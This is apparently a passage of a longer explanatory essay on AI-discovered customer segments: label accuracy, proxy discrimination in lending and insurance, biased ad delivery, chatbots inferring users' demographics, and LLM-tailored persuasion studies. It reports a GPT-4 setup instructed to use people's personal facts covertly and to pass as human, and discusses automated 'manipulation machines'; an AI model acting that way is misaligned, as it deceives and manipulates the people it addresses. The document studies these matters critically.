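Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) advises people who use these results, and most of its advice would apply to groups of customers too. It starts from the premise that a cluster's name is an interpretation, not a measurement. Two runs on the same data will give different clusters, so a difference in size between two clusters may be noise. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to meet its privacy thresholds, so some published clusters combine unrelated activities. For estimating how common something is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories and using the discovered clusters only to illustrate what each category contains.

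The appendix also warns against questions that force an answer. If a researcher asks for each user's attitude to running, Claude will supply one for everybody, and might infer from a request for book recommendations that the user prefers sedentary activities. If the researcher asks for the problem in each conversation, Claude will report one every time. Anthropic's remedy is to offer a "nothing notable" option. Similarly, Mitsuhashi and colleagues' prompt lets the model leave a purchase undescribed and includes "unknown" as an option in every fixed category.

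A cluster's name can also sound more severe than the typical conversation inside it, because the name tends to reflect the most worrying members. This happens partly because Clio's prompts favour naming harm clearly, and partly because Claude tends to name an issue even when it is minor. According to the appendix, ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without hedging may be labelled "overconfidence".

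### Members whom the name does not fit

Even a real group with a good name will contain people the name does not fit. Mitsuhashi and colleagues measured how often their inferences about individuals were right by comparing them with a survey that the Amazon customers had filled in about themselves. A language model used the tags and fixed categories of 3,781 customers to estimate how likely each customer was to have each of ten attributes.

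The researchers scored these estimates by AUC, the "area under the curve". The curve plots true alarms against false alarms at every possible cut-off, but the number has a simpler meaning:

$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{score of a person with the attribute} > \text{score of a person without it})$$

The AUC is the probability that the system scored a randomly chosen customer who became pregnant higher than a randomly chosen customer who didn't, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

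| Attribute | Customers who reported it | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became pregnant | 145 | 0.780 | 0.735–0.823 |
| Had a child | 159 | 0.743 | 0.701–0.781 |
| Wheelchair use | 98 | 0.705 | 0.647–0.763 |
| Diabetes | 613 | 0.615 | 0.590–0.641 |
| Marijuana | 1,190 | 0.578 | 0.558–0.597 |
| Divorce | 63 | 0.565 | 0.484–0.647 |
| Alcohol | 2,351 | 0.551 | 0.533–0.569 |
| Cigarettes | 901 | 0.531 | 0.511–0.551 |
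| Moved house | 1,085 | 0.524 | 0.496–0.555 |
| Lost a job | 594 | 0.517 | 0.488–0.545 |

The mean is 0.611. The system ranked pregnancy moderately well, presumably because pregnant people buy things that others don't. For divorce, job loss and moving house, the interval includes 0.5, so the system's ranking may be no better than guessing.

A system with an AUC of 0.78 can still label more people wrongly than correctly. About 9% of the customers who answered the question on life events had become pregnant. Suppose the system's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for pregnant customers and one for the rest, and an advertiser sets the cut-off to find half of the pregnant ones. Among 1,000 customers, the advertiser would label about 45 correctly and about 125 wrongly. The share of wrong labels would be higher for a rarer condition.

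When the model was given each customer's full purchase history instead of the tags, the mean AUC was also 0.611. Turning purchases into tags therefore made little difference to AUC on average, so the limit is either the model or the purchase data. A stronger model might do better than the modest one the researchers used. But the system is not given dates, and it is hard to see how any model could tell from undated orders for household goods that somebody lost a job in a particular year.

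The test has gaps that matter for the bank. It covered ten survey questions, not the discovered labels, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues left measuring how well tags match their products for future work. They did not measure accuracy on bank customers. The Amazon customers had each made about 370 purchases over roughly five years, which is far more evidence than the bank's system has about its average customer.

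In the Amazon data, the model described the buyers of a personal-development workbook as having "recently initiated a mental health or therapy journey" and gave this description a score of 0.45. If the score is an accurate probability, 45 of every 100 people given this description because they bought the workbook have started therapy, but the purchase doesn't show which 45. If staff set the cut-off at 0.4, they would count all 100 as being in therapy, while a cut-off of 0.5 would exclude them all.

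Even the 45 is uncertain, because Mitsuhashi and colleagues do not claim that the scores are calibrated. The true number could be 10 or 70. For the three traits where a tag matched a survey question, they checked whether higher scores go with true labels. The AUC was about 0.67 for wheelchair use, 0.61 for diabetes and 0.55 for pregnancy, and the pregnancy result was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

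A label can also become outdated. *You Are What You Bought* (2025) describes a system in which a language model gave 300 regular customers of an online retailer their three main personas from a list of 20. The researchers ran it separately on each customer's purchases from the first and second half of a year, and only 54 customers (18%) received the same three personas both times. Matching all three is a strict test, and a conventional method based on how recently, how often and how much people buy gave only four customers the same result both times. Some of the customers whose personas changed had no doubt changed their habits. A business that stored the first set of personas would have at least one wrong persona for most customers by the second half of the year.

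### What a fluent name hides

A label such as "recently initiated a mental health or therapy journey" looks like a fact from somebody's file, even if it is based on an uncertain score such as 0.45. The database may also store the score, but a marketer who searches for people in therapy and gets a list of names has little reason to check it. *LangLasso* lists "misleading fluency", or persuasive wording that hides factual mistakes, among the risks of its own method. Better language models make this problem worse in one respect, because people are more likely to double-check a clumsy label.

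A name also brings in the model's associations with that kind of person. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the word associations of people and language models. When people from different social groups interpreted ambiguous prompts directly, classifiers could tell the groups apart by their answers only 46% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The models' answers made the groups easier to tell apart than they really are. The study did not involve naming clusters, but a model that exaggerates group differences in this way may well turn a small statistical tendency, such as buying slightly more baby food, into a detailed description of a young mother.

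In 2017 Julia Angwin, Madeleine Varner and Ariana Tobin of the news organisation ProPublica reported, in *Facebook Enabled Advertisers to Reach "Jew Haters"*, that Facebook's advertising system offered categories such as "Jew hater" and "How to burn jews". An algorithm had built these categories from what users typed into profile fields such as employer and field of study. Nearly 2,300 people fell into them. The reporters paid $30 to promote three posts to this audience, and Facebook approved the posts within 15 minutes.

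Facebook removed the categories after ProPublica asked about them. It later restored about 5,000 of the most commonly used targeting terms, such as "nurse" and "teacher", after staff had read through them. The error was that the system offered advertisers a category whose name nobody at the company had read, not that the name fit its members badly. Some users may have typed the words as a joke, but presumably many meant them, and a more accurate category would have been more useful to an extremist.

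### When people never learn their label

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that labels can change the people they describe. Unlike quarks, people can know how others classify them. They may adopt the description, resist it, or behave differently because institutions treat them differently. The classification then has to change to still fit them. Hacking called this a looping effect.

Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality. His 2006 essay *Making Up People* describes how a few sensational cases around 1970 gave unhappy people and their therapists a new way to understand distress. Patients at first had two or three personalities, and within a decade the average was 17. Doctors then added the new pattern to their description of the disorder. On Hacking's account, the diagnosis had become a way to be a person, supported by clinics, experts and television programmes, and the patients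 were not pretending.

A label can change people who don't know about it, through how institutions treat them. The bank's customers don't know that they are "financially-literate middle-aged retail investors", so they can't live up to the description or reject it. But Hacking did not require that each person know the label. In *The Social Construction of What?* (1999) he discussed children with severe autism, who might not understand the diagnosis at all, and counted its effects on the whole class of children and on the people close to them as part of the loop.

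A bank's label could reinforce itself through a customer's payments. Suppose the software tags a customer an "education-investing parent" because she once paid a tutoring firm on behalf of a neighbour. She then gets offers for tuition loans and children's savings accounts, and fewer offers for other products. She opens one of the accounts for a niece. Her new payments match more patterns that carry the same tag, so the bank has stronger evidence for the label, and a later accuracy test would count it as correct. Mitsuhashi and colleagues did not test for this effect, so its strength is unknown, but staff at the bank can already see how often each tag's members click on campaigns.

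Half of Hacking's loop depends on people knowing their label, which lets them organise around it and force experts to revise it, as gay people did with the psychiatric diagnosis of homosexuality. Bank customers can't do this if they have never heard of the group the bank has sorted them into, even if the sorting changes what they buy.

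## How a discovered group stands in for race, sex or health

A label such as "ongoing insurance subscriber" can carry information about a bank customer's ethnicity or health even though it mentions neither. A customer who has never heard of her label can't find out whether it tracks these traits, and the bank may not know either, because it may hold no record of them.

Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants, of whom 3,000 (3%) belong to an ethnic minority. The lender doesn't ask about ethnicity. Its software clusters the applicants by their payments and finds a segment of 500 people, which a language model names "late-evening shoppers who make frequent small transfers". The minority makes up 37% of this segment (185 people), about twelve times its share of all applicants.

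### Why deleting the trait does not help

A lender might leave ethnicity out of its data to avoid discriminating. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, notes that researchers have a low opinion of this approach, which they call blindness, because machine learning can recreate the missing trait from the remaining data.

Habits that are each weak evidence of group membership can be much stronger evidence in combination. Suppose that three habits are each 2.7 times as common among the minority as among other applicants: using a certain grocer, shopping after nine in the evening, and making small transfers. An applicant with one of these habits has a 7.7% chance of belonging to the minority. If the habits are unrelated to each other within each group, having all three is about 20 times as common among the minority (2.7 × 2.7 × 2.7), and an applicant who has all three has a 38%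 chance of belonging to it. Someone reviewing the data column by column would have little reason to remove any of the three. Clustering looks for habits that go together, so it is well suited to finding such combinations.

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, distinguish a simple proxy, which is a single feature that reveals a trait, from a complex proxy, which is a set of features that reveal it together. Their example is a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Once girls have been graduating for a while, neither attendance nor age alone reveals much about a person's sex, but everyone who attended the school and is above a certain age is a man. Location data can work in the same way. Some advertising technology can locate a phone to within a metre, which is precise enough to show which public toilet or place of worship its owner visits.

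When software stores a discovered segment as a tag, the lender has a simpler proxy, with one column holding the information that the three habits held jointly. The tag makes that information easier to act on, but it also lets an auditor check one thing instead of thousands of combinations. The check would be incomplete, because a customer at a bank like the one Mitsuhashi and colleagues describe can have many tags, and several harmless-looking tags could together reveal something that no single tag does.

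Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that removing the obvious proxies as well leads a model to use less obvious ones. Their example is an insurer whose model may not use genetic test results or family history. If genes help to predict claims, a model trained to predict claims will pick up the same information from television viewing, spending or movements. Nobody has to intend this, and the insurer may never notice, since the model keeps whatever correlates with claims. More data and better algorithms help the model find better substitutes.

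### How much a segment gives away

*Proxy capacity* is the extent to which someone could reconstruct a protected characteristic from a feature. A common way to measure it is *mutual information*, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another:

$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid X)$$

Here *X* records whether an applicant is in the segment, and *Z* is 1 for members of the minority and 0 for everyone else. *H(Z)* is the uncertainty about *Z* for an applicant picked at random, and *H(Z | X)* is the average uncertainty that remains after learning *X*. In the lender's case *H(Z)* is 0.194 bits, and learning *X* removes only 0.005 bits, or about 2.5%. This measure makes the segment look harmless because it averages a large change for the 500 applicants inside the segment with a very small one for the 99,500 outside it, whose chance of belonging to the minority falls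 from 3% to 2.8%.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes judging a feature by its most revealing part instead. Sharma works at Upstart, a US lending company, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods. The test flags a feature if, in some region of its values,

$$P(Z=1 \mid X) \ge T, \qquad T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}$$

*P(Z=1 | X)* is the share of people in that region who belong to the protected group, which is 0.37 for the segment. *π* is the group's share of the whole population, here 0.03. *B* is a *Bayes factor*, which measures how many times as common a region is among members of the group as among everyone else. The lender chooses the largest *B* it will tolerate. The formula then multiplies the odds that a random applicant belongs to the group (3 to 97) by *B* and converts the result back into a share, which is the threshold *T*.

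The segment holds 185 of the 3,000 minority applicants (6.17%) and 315 of the 97,000 others (0.325%), so its Bayes factor is about 19. If the lender sets *B* at exactly 19, then *T* is 0.57/1.54, or 0.3701, and the segment isn't flagged because its minority share is just below that, at 0.3700. Replacing one of the other applicants with a minority applicant would trigger the flag. If the lender sets *B* at 3, as Sharma does in one illustration, *T* falls to 0.085 and the segment is well above it. The formula therefore doesn't settle how high a minority share is too high, and Sharma notes that regulators haven't settled it either.

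The formula holds groups of different sizes to the same standard. A simpler rule might flag any region where 95% of people belong to one group. That rule would require a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for a 3% minority. The lender's segment would not be flagged until 475 of its 500 members came from the minority.

Sharma compared measures on artificial data in which 20% of people belonged to the protected group. The table gives the results for links between feature and group that had the same strength (19 on Sharma's scale) but different shapes.

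| Shape of the link | Highest share of members in any region | Mutual information | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises smoothly across the feature | 0.81 | 0.204 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Confined to one pocket | 0.78 | 0.098 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Confined to a value that 1% of people have | 0.74 | 0.009 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

An auditor using correlation would miss the pocket entirely, and one using mutual information would miss the rare value. Discovered segments tend to be small, so they resemble the cases in the lower two rows.

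Mutual information can mislead in the same way on real data. Weerts and colleagues calculated it for a well-known extract from the 1994 US census and then looked at the raw counts. Family role had the strongest link with sex, at 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, which sounds moderate. But 19,715 of the 19,716 people in the category "husband" were men. Sharma found that, in the same data, "born in the United States" had higher mutual information with being Asian or Pacific Islander than "born in China", "born in India" or "born in Vietnam", all of which the new test flagged. This is probably because most of the sample was born in the United States, so a slight shift in that group outweighs a strong one in a much smaller group.

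Searching for the worst region can turn up regions that are bad only by chance. Among 1,000 segments of five people each, about eight would contain two or more members of a 3% minority by chance. Those segments would be at least 40% minority, which is over the lender's threshold. Sharma recommends comparing a cautious lower estimate with *T*. For the segment of 500, that estimate is about 33.5%, so the finding still holds, though the implied Bayes factor is about 16 rather than 19.

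Lenders also rarely know applicants' ethnicity, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. If the estimated probability of being a minority averaged 0.7 for minority applicants and just under 0.01 for everyone else, the lender would calculate that the segment was 26% minority instead of 37%. Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate, but the correction fails if the feature under test overlaps with the data used for the estimates. Such overlap could easily occur with discovered segments, because clustering software often has access to addresses.

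### Passing the four-fifths rule

Suppose the lender rejects everyone in the segment and accepts everyone else. It accepts 2,815 of the 3,000 minority applicants (93.8%) and 96,685 of the 97,000 others (99.7%). The first rate divided by the second is 0.94. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a US rule of thumb for hiring, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Lenders calculate the same kind of ratio, and this lender's is well above 0.8.

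The lender would pass even if all 500 people in the segment belonged to the minority, because it would still accept 2,500 of 3,000 minority applicants, or 83.3%. A lender can therefore reject everyone in a segment made up entirely of one ethnic group and still stay above the limit.

The lender rejects 6.2% of minority applicants and 0.3% of the others, so a minority applicant is 19 times as likely to be rejected. This ratio is the Bayes factor again, because the lender rejects exactly the applicants in the segment. The ratio of 0.94 is also correct, but it compares the two groups' chances of approval, which are similar because most minority applicants are outside the segment. The ratio of 19 shows how unevenly the rule's rejections fall on the two groups.

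Neither figure proves that the lender discriminated. Most of the people it rejected, 315 out of 500, do not belong to the minority, and the segment may predict something a lender can reasonably care about. But passing the test once does not mean the lender can safely use more segments like this one. If it used four with no overlap between them, the ratio would drop to 0.76 and fail, even though each segment passes on its own.

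### When a proxy is a legitimate predictor

"Proxy discrimination" has several meanings. Tschantz analyzed earlier definitions and found that they combine a handful of elements. The lender's segment has most of these elements.

| Element | Meaning | The lender's segment |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The feature reveals the trait | Yes: 37% against 3% |
| Proxy use | The feature affects the decision | Yes: the lender rejects everyone in it |
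| Target unused | The decision does not use the trait itself | Yes: the lender has no record of ethnicity |
| Bottom-line impact | Decisions end up associated with the trait | Yes: 6.2% rejected against 0.3% |
| Consequential use | Using the feature causes that association | Yes: the lender uses nothing else |
| Substitution | The model uses the feature because the trait is missing | Unknown |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses the feature because it reveals the trait | Unknown |

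Tschantz concludes that no single definition of proxy discrimination is clearly best and that the term covers a cluster of related concerns. A feature's capacity to act as a proxy is weak grounds for an accusation on its own, because it can be measured in so many ways that an auditor could accuse a great many features.

Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination by capacity-induced use, one of the two unknowns in the table. On their account, a neutral-looking practice is proxy discrimination if it is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it burdens a protected group. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. People join such groups when cancer runs in the family, which is why membership predicts claims,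 so the insurer would almost certainly be discriminating by proxy on genetic information. It would probably not be discriminating by proxy on race, even if most of the people paying more were Black. Membership would stop predicting claims if the insurer knew each applicant's genetic risk, but would predict them as well as before if it knew each applicant's race instead.

The lender's most natural defence is that the segment really does predict who will repay. Suppose that 6.2% of the people in it would default, against 4.2% of everyone else. This could happen because minority applicants default at a rate of 10% and other applicants at 4%, whichever segment they are in, perhaps because decades of low pay have left the minority with fewer savings. The segment would then look risky only because it contains a larger share of minority applicants, and the lender would be using it as a stand-in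 for ethnicity. But the same figures could also arise if everyone in the segment defaulted at 6.2% and everyone outside it at 4.2%, regardless of ethnicity. The segment would then be a genuine predictor, although minority applicants would still be rejected at 19 times the rate of others. The lender can't tell which is true without knowing its applicants' ethnicity, which it removed from its data to be fair.

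A lender in the first situation might still argue that its predictions are accurate. Prince and Schwarcz reply that the laws ban the use of certain traits even when they are accurate predictors, because legislators wanted to prevent particular outcomes. A person with a worrying genetic test result who can't find work is in the position the law meant to prevent, whether the employer saw the result or a model inferred it. This is a good answer when the proxy's accuracy comes from the protected trait, but a much weaker one when it comes from something else.

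Credit information is the standard hard case. Insurers use it to predict claims, and critics suspect it works by standing in for race or income. Prince and Schwarcz write that much of the evidence suggests instead that credit records reflect how careful people are. Sharma treats credit scores as a feature that reviewers have agreed to accept even though it differs between groups, and proposes using such features as reference points when choosing *B*. This is practical, but if an accepted feature turned out to be a proxy, the tolerance for every new feature would have been based on it.

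Whether a more accurate model reduces proxy discrimination depends on why the trait predicts the outcome. Prince and Schwarcz describe three cases:

- In *indirect* proxy discrimination, the trait matters only because it stands in for something measurable that the model lacks. If a job needs tall people and a model has no data on height, it may infer sex from viewing habits. Give it the applicants' heights and the problem disappears.
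- In *opaque* proxy discrimination, the trait stands in for something that nobody can yet measure well. Young women tend to drive more safely than young men, and insurers have had no good measure of care at the wheel. Devices that record sudden braking could make sex unnecessary to the prediction.
- In *causal* proxy discrimination, the trait itself produces the outcome. The gene for Huntington's disease all but guarantees the illness, so no other information can replace it. A better model would only become better at inferring the gene, for instance from visits to a support group's website.

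The three cases often occur together, as they do with sex and life expectancy, and are very hard to separate in a working system. Health information tends towards the causal case. A label like "recently initiated new medication" helps an insurer forecast medical bills because the people it is applied to are ill, and a more accurate version of the label would single them out more reliably.

### Advertising that chooses its own audience

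After an advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, an algorithm decides which members see the advertisement, favouring those it expects to respond. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues isolated the algorithm's effect by buying advertisements for different jobs and housing with the same target audience and budget. Advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 72% white and 90% male. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

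Facebook does not report viewers' race, so the researchers built audiences from voter records that list it. They drew Black and white voters from different regions, then used Facebook's report of where people saw the advertisement to infer viewers' race. They also tried images so transparent that people couldn't see them but software could detect them. Delivery was still skewed, which means the algorithm was acting on the picture's content before any viewer could react to it.

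The company also offered *lookalike audiences*. An advertiser uploads a list of its customers, and Facebook finds other users who resemble them. The result is a discovered group in the strict sense, since nobody states what its members have in common. After settling a lawsuit in 2019, Facebook made a second version of the tool for housing, job and credit advertisements, which left out sensitive features such as age, gender and postcode. Because advertisers could use both versions, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues compared them directly in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2022). They found that removing the features could fail to remove the bias. The version without gender produced audiences with much the same gender skew as the version that used it.

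In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over housing advertisements and settled the case at the same time. Meta agreed to retire the modified tool and to build a system that would narrow the gap between the people an advertiser chose and the people who saw the advertisement. It also paid $115,054, the largest penalty available under the Fair Housing Act but a trivial sum for Meta. Earlier remedies had concentrated on targeting, while this agreement also covered delivery.

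Imana, Korolova and Heidemann's *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) addressed the possibility that Ali and colleagues had only found men and women to be interested in different jobs. It paired jobs with the same requirements at employers whose staff have different gender mixes. Delivering pizza for Domino's and delivering groceries for Instacart require similar qualifications, but most Domino's drivers are men, while Instacart's drivers are more evenly mixed. Facebook showed the Domino's advertisement to a more male audience than the Instacart one. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, so showing people relevant job advertisements does not inevitably produce it.

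*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could guess people's traits from descriptions of the advertisements they had seen. The study used 435,314 advertisements that 891 Australian volunteers saw on Facebook between 2021 and 2023. From a person's full history, the model got gender right 75% of the time. It named the right political party 40% of the time, against 20% for guesses drawn from national voting figures. For income, it did no better than always guessing the most common bracket.

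During the period the data cover, Meta removed advertisers' options to target people by health causes, religion, politics or sexual orientation. Chen and colleagues point out that this limits what advertisers can request but does not restrict the delivery algorithm. Their data can't show how much of the pattern came from delivery and how much from advertisers' choices, since both determined what the volunteers saw. Newer models seem to be better at inferring gender from the pattern. On the same 100 browsing sessions, GPT-4o got gender right 60% of the time and GPT-5 76%, while human judges averaged 74%. GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o at inferring party preference.

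### Chatbots that infer who is asking

Chatbots can sort people without creating segments that an auditor could examine. *Implicit personalisation* means that a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's apparent age, sex, race or class, although the user has stated none of them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek et al., 2025) tested models in conversations containing stereotypical hints about the user. The models inferred demographic traits from the hints, and for some groups the inference persisted after the user had stated a different identity.

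Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured how such hints affect recommendations. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration, teenage slang or a question about playground games, and ended each one by asking for five films. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child changed the recommendations of all five models they tested, while cues suggesting a white user did not change any model's. The more the cues changed a model's internal activity, the more the films tended to change, with correlations of up to 0.87. A signal inside the model thus acts like the tag in the bank's system, except that no employee can search for it or read its name. Removing the corresponding signal suppressed the effect of some cues, and often worked better than telling the model to ignore demographics.

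The five models were small, and film recommendations matter little. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts about health, legal rights and salary to three models, including GPT-5.2. The user's race and gender should make no difference to the answers. The prompts signalled that the user was Black or white, or male or female, in up to four ways: a first name, an explicit statement, earlier conversations with a real user from that group, and, for race, African American English.

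The conclusion about bias depended on the signal. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least one signal of race suggested that the model favoured Black users and at least one other suggested that it favoured white users. The same was true of gender. An auditor who used a single signal would have disagreed with the majority of signals about the direction of bias in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. On average, answers were more alike between Black and white users who gave the same signal (a correlation of 0.98) than between users of the same race who gave different signals (0.66).

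Tonneau and colleagues found that models often failed to pick up signals of a user's race. Asked to name the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99% of users who had stated that they were Black, but only about 10% of those who wrote in African American English and fewer than 2% of those with an earlier conversation attached. The signals also changed the reading level of the prompts. Past conversations made them harder to read and dialect made them simpler, and reading level alone was associated with different answers in every model and topic. Tonneau and colleagues report that a 2026 follow-up by Neplenbroek's team found the topic of earlier conversation to be an important predictor of the advice a model gives.

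One of the models, OLMo-2, never classified a dialect user as Black, yet its answers to dialect users differed from its answers to other users more than any other model's did. In Tschantz's terms, the dialect affected the decision even though the model had not inferred the user's race in any form that questioning could reveal. An auditor who asked the model for the user's race would therefore have missed the difference in advice.

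These results weaken any claim, based on a single kind of cue, that a chatbot treats one race better or worse, but they don't show that chatbots treat everyone alike. They suggest that people who write in a certain way get different answers because of it, and that the burden on a racial group therefore depends on how many of its members write that way, just as the burden from the lender's segment depends on how many of the group's members fall into it.

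With memory, an AI system can carry an inference about a user into later conversations. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used ChatGPT's memory feature or custom instructions to give accounts opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in fresh sessions. Answers to the account with Republican-leaning opinions mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democratic-leaning account mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. With two political personas and eight questions, the study can show that the effect occurs but not how common it is.

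AI agents that act for people may carry such assumptions into everyday choices. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 506 ordinary situations in which agents chose differently depending on the race, gender or politics of their assigned persona. When choosing between formal and informal channels, such as booking a childcare place through an online portal or texting the provider, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal one 40% of the time, compared with 57% for white, Black and Asian personas. The researchers searched for such differences and discarded scenarios without one, so the 506 situations don't show how often agents behave this way. They also told the agents each persona's identity instead of having them infer it.

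Alexander and colleagues asked 500 Americans which cases most deserved review, and some accepted a stereotype because they found it believable. In one scenario, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look overly fearful, but another thought it was realistic.

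## Using the groups to persuade, exploit and set prices

A business benefits from knowing which customers have recently started new medication only if it treats them differently. It can word its messages to them differently, target them with an offer that most people would refuse, or charge them a different price. A more accurate label helps with all three, but much more with some than with others.

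### From a label to a message

A campaign aimed at a group has four steps: choosing the group, writing a message for it, measuring the response, and adjusting the group or the message. Software can now do each of them, although businesses mostly have a person choose the group. At the Japanese bank, for instance, staff can already see how often each tag's members click, so a short program could pick the tag whose members click most often. Advertising platforms' delivery algorithms also automate part of the choice.

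Writing political arguments tailored to individuals can take little human work. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) describes a web application that put facts people had reported about themselves, such as age, religion and party, into a prompt. GPT-4 then wrote each person an argument of about 200 words on the spot. Its instructions were to use the facts without mentioning them and to pass as human. Nobody read an argument before its recipient did. The same program would work if the prompt contained a group label discovered by an AI system.

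Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation*, used a language model to estimate how many people would click on an advertisement before it runs. They tested this on one week of a Google campaign for a jelly product, aimed at five groups such as mothers aged 45 to 54. For each of the 974,423 times the advertisement appeared, the model predicted whether someone fitting the group's description would click. Its estimates of daily clicks per group were off by 26% on average, and its typical error was about half that of the best simpler method. One-line descriptions of the groups worked better than detailed ones. Choi and colleagues compared many prompts on this single campaign and reported the best, so the method would probably do worse on another product.

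Once software can score messages, it can keep the better ones, write more like them, and repeat the process. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) called such a system a "manipulation machine" because it could target people without human input. Someone would still set the goal and budget, but might never read the messages or learn which group received each one.

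### What tailoring adds

Early experiments suggested that tailored messages persuade better. In 2024, Simchon and colleagues found that political advertisements matched to people's personalities worked better than unmatched ones. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, also from 2024, reports similar results from seven sub-studies on products, politics and health, in which ChatGPT matched its messages to traits such as personality and moral values. The sub-studies measured people's attitudes and what they said they intended to do.

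Hackenburg and Margetts got a different result from a larger sample of 8,587 Americans. Each participant in the main groups read one message on one of four issues, such as sanctions on China. Compared with no message, messages written without any personal data raised support by 6.20 percentage points and messages tailored to the reader raised it by 4.83, a gap that chance could easily explain. Messages tailored to somebody else raised it by 3.12 points. Tailoring to nine facts about the reader worked no better than tailoring to one. Hackenburg and Margetts described this as a lower bound on what models could do, and in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they repeated that they expected later experiments to find an advantage for tailoring.

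*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to show that GPT-4 could use personal facts to persuade people. In 600 ten-minute debates, 900 people each argued against either another participant or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received six facts about the person they were debating, including age, education and party. The odds of someone ending up in closer agreement with their opponent were 81% higher against GPT-4 with these facts than against a human without them.

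That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data isolates the effect of tailoring. Salvi and colleagues originally reported a statistically significant difference between the two, but in September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with a 95% interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, which includes zero. The study is still good evidence that GPT-4 with personal data outdebated ordinary people, but it can no longer establish that the personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive.

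*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, which involved 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and their typed reasons for it. Others were trained on such data plus nine demographic and political facts about each person. On average, personal data added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect of a conversation (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of using it added more than one point.

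Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points of persuasion compared with simply instructing it to be persuasive, a far larger gain than from using information about the person. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.30 points of extra persuasion, so using everything the models knew about a person had roughly the same effect as one and a half more claims.

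These experiments tailored messages to individuals, whereas *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tailored them to groups, which is closer to what a business with customer segments does. The study divided Americans into 24 groups by age, sex, politics and religiosity, and had people and GPT-4.5 write charity appeals for each group. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or give some of it away.

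In the first trial, with 658 participants, appeals written for the reader's own group raised no more than generic ones, while appeals written for a different group did worse. In the second, with 642 participants, appeals written for the reader's own group received 13.7% of the bonus and generic ones 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The model's appeals were the same in both trials, but the human writers in the second wrote for people like themselves.

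### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each experiment compares. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that personality-matched advertisements written by a language model did about as well as those written by people, winning 51.1% of choices against 48.9%. When both sides instead used general techniques, such as appeals to authority or popularity, the model's advertisements won 59.1% of choices. Neither comparison includes an untailored message by the same writer, so neither measures what tailoring adds.

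The kind of information also matters, because someone's personality may be a better guide to which wording they like than their age or party is to what would change their mind on sanctions. Hackenburg and Margetts suspect that GPT-4 misjudged what small demographic groups believe, or stereotyped them in ways their members found off-putting. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, GPT-4 was limited to one or two sentences at a time and could not win by supplying a lot of information, so picking the right argument for the person may have counted for more. Their experiment was also small for this purpose, and its wide interval is compatible with either a tiny or a large benefit.

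Other work supports the idea that AI persuades mainly through the volume of information it gives. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched AI systems against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had picked the issues and prepared in advance. The AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and averaged 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did as well as debaters who had practised against it. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 participants and found that current models also persuade people more than standard campaign advertisements do.

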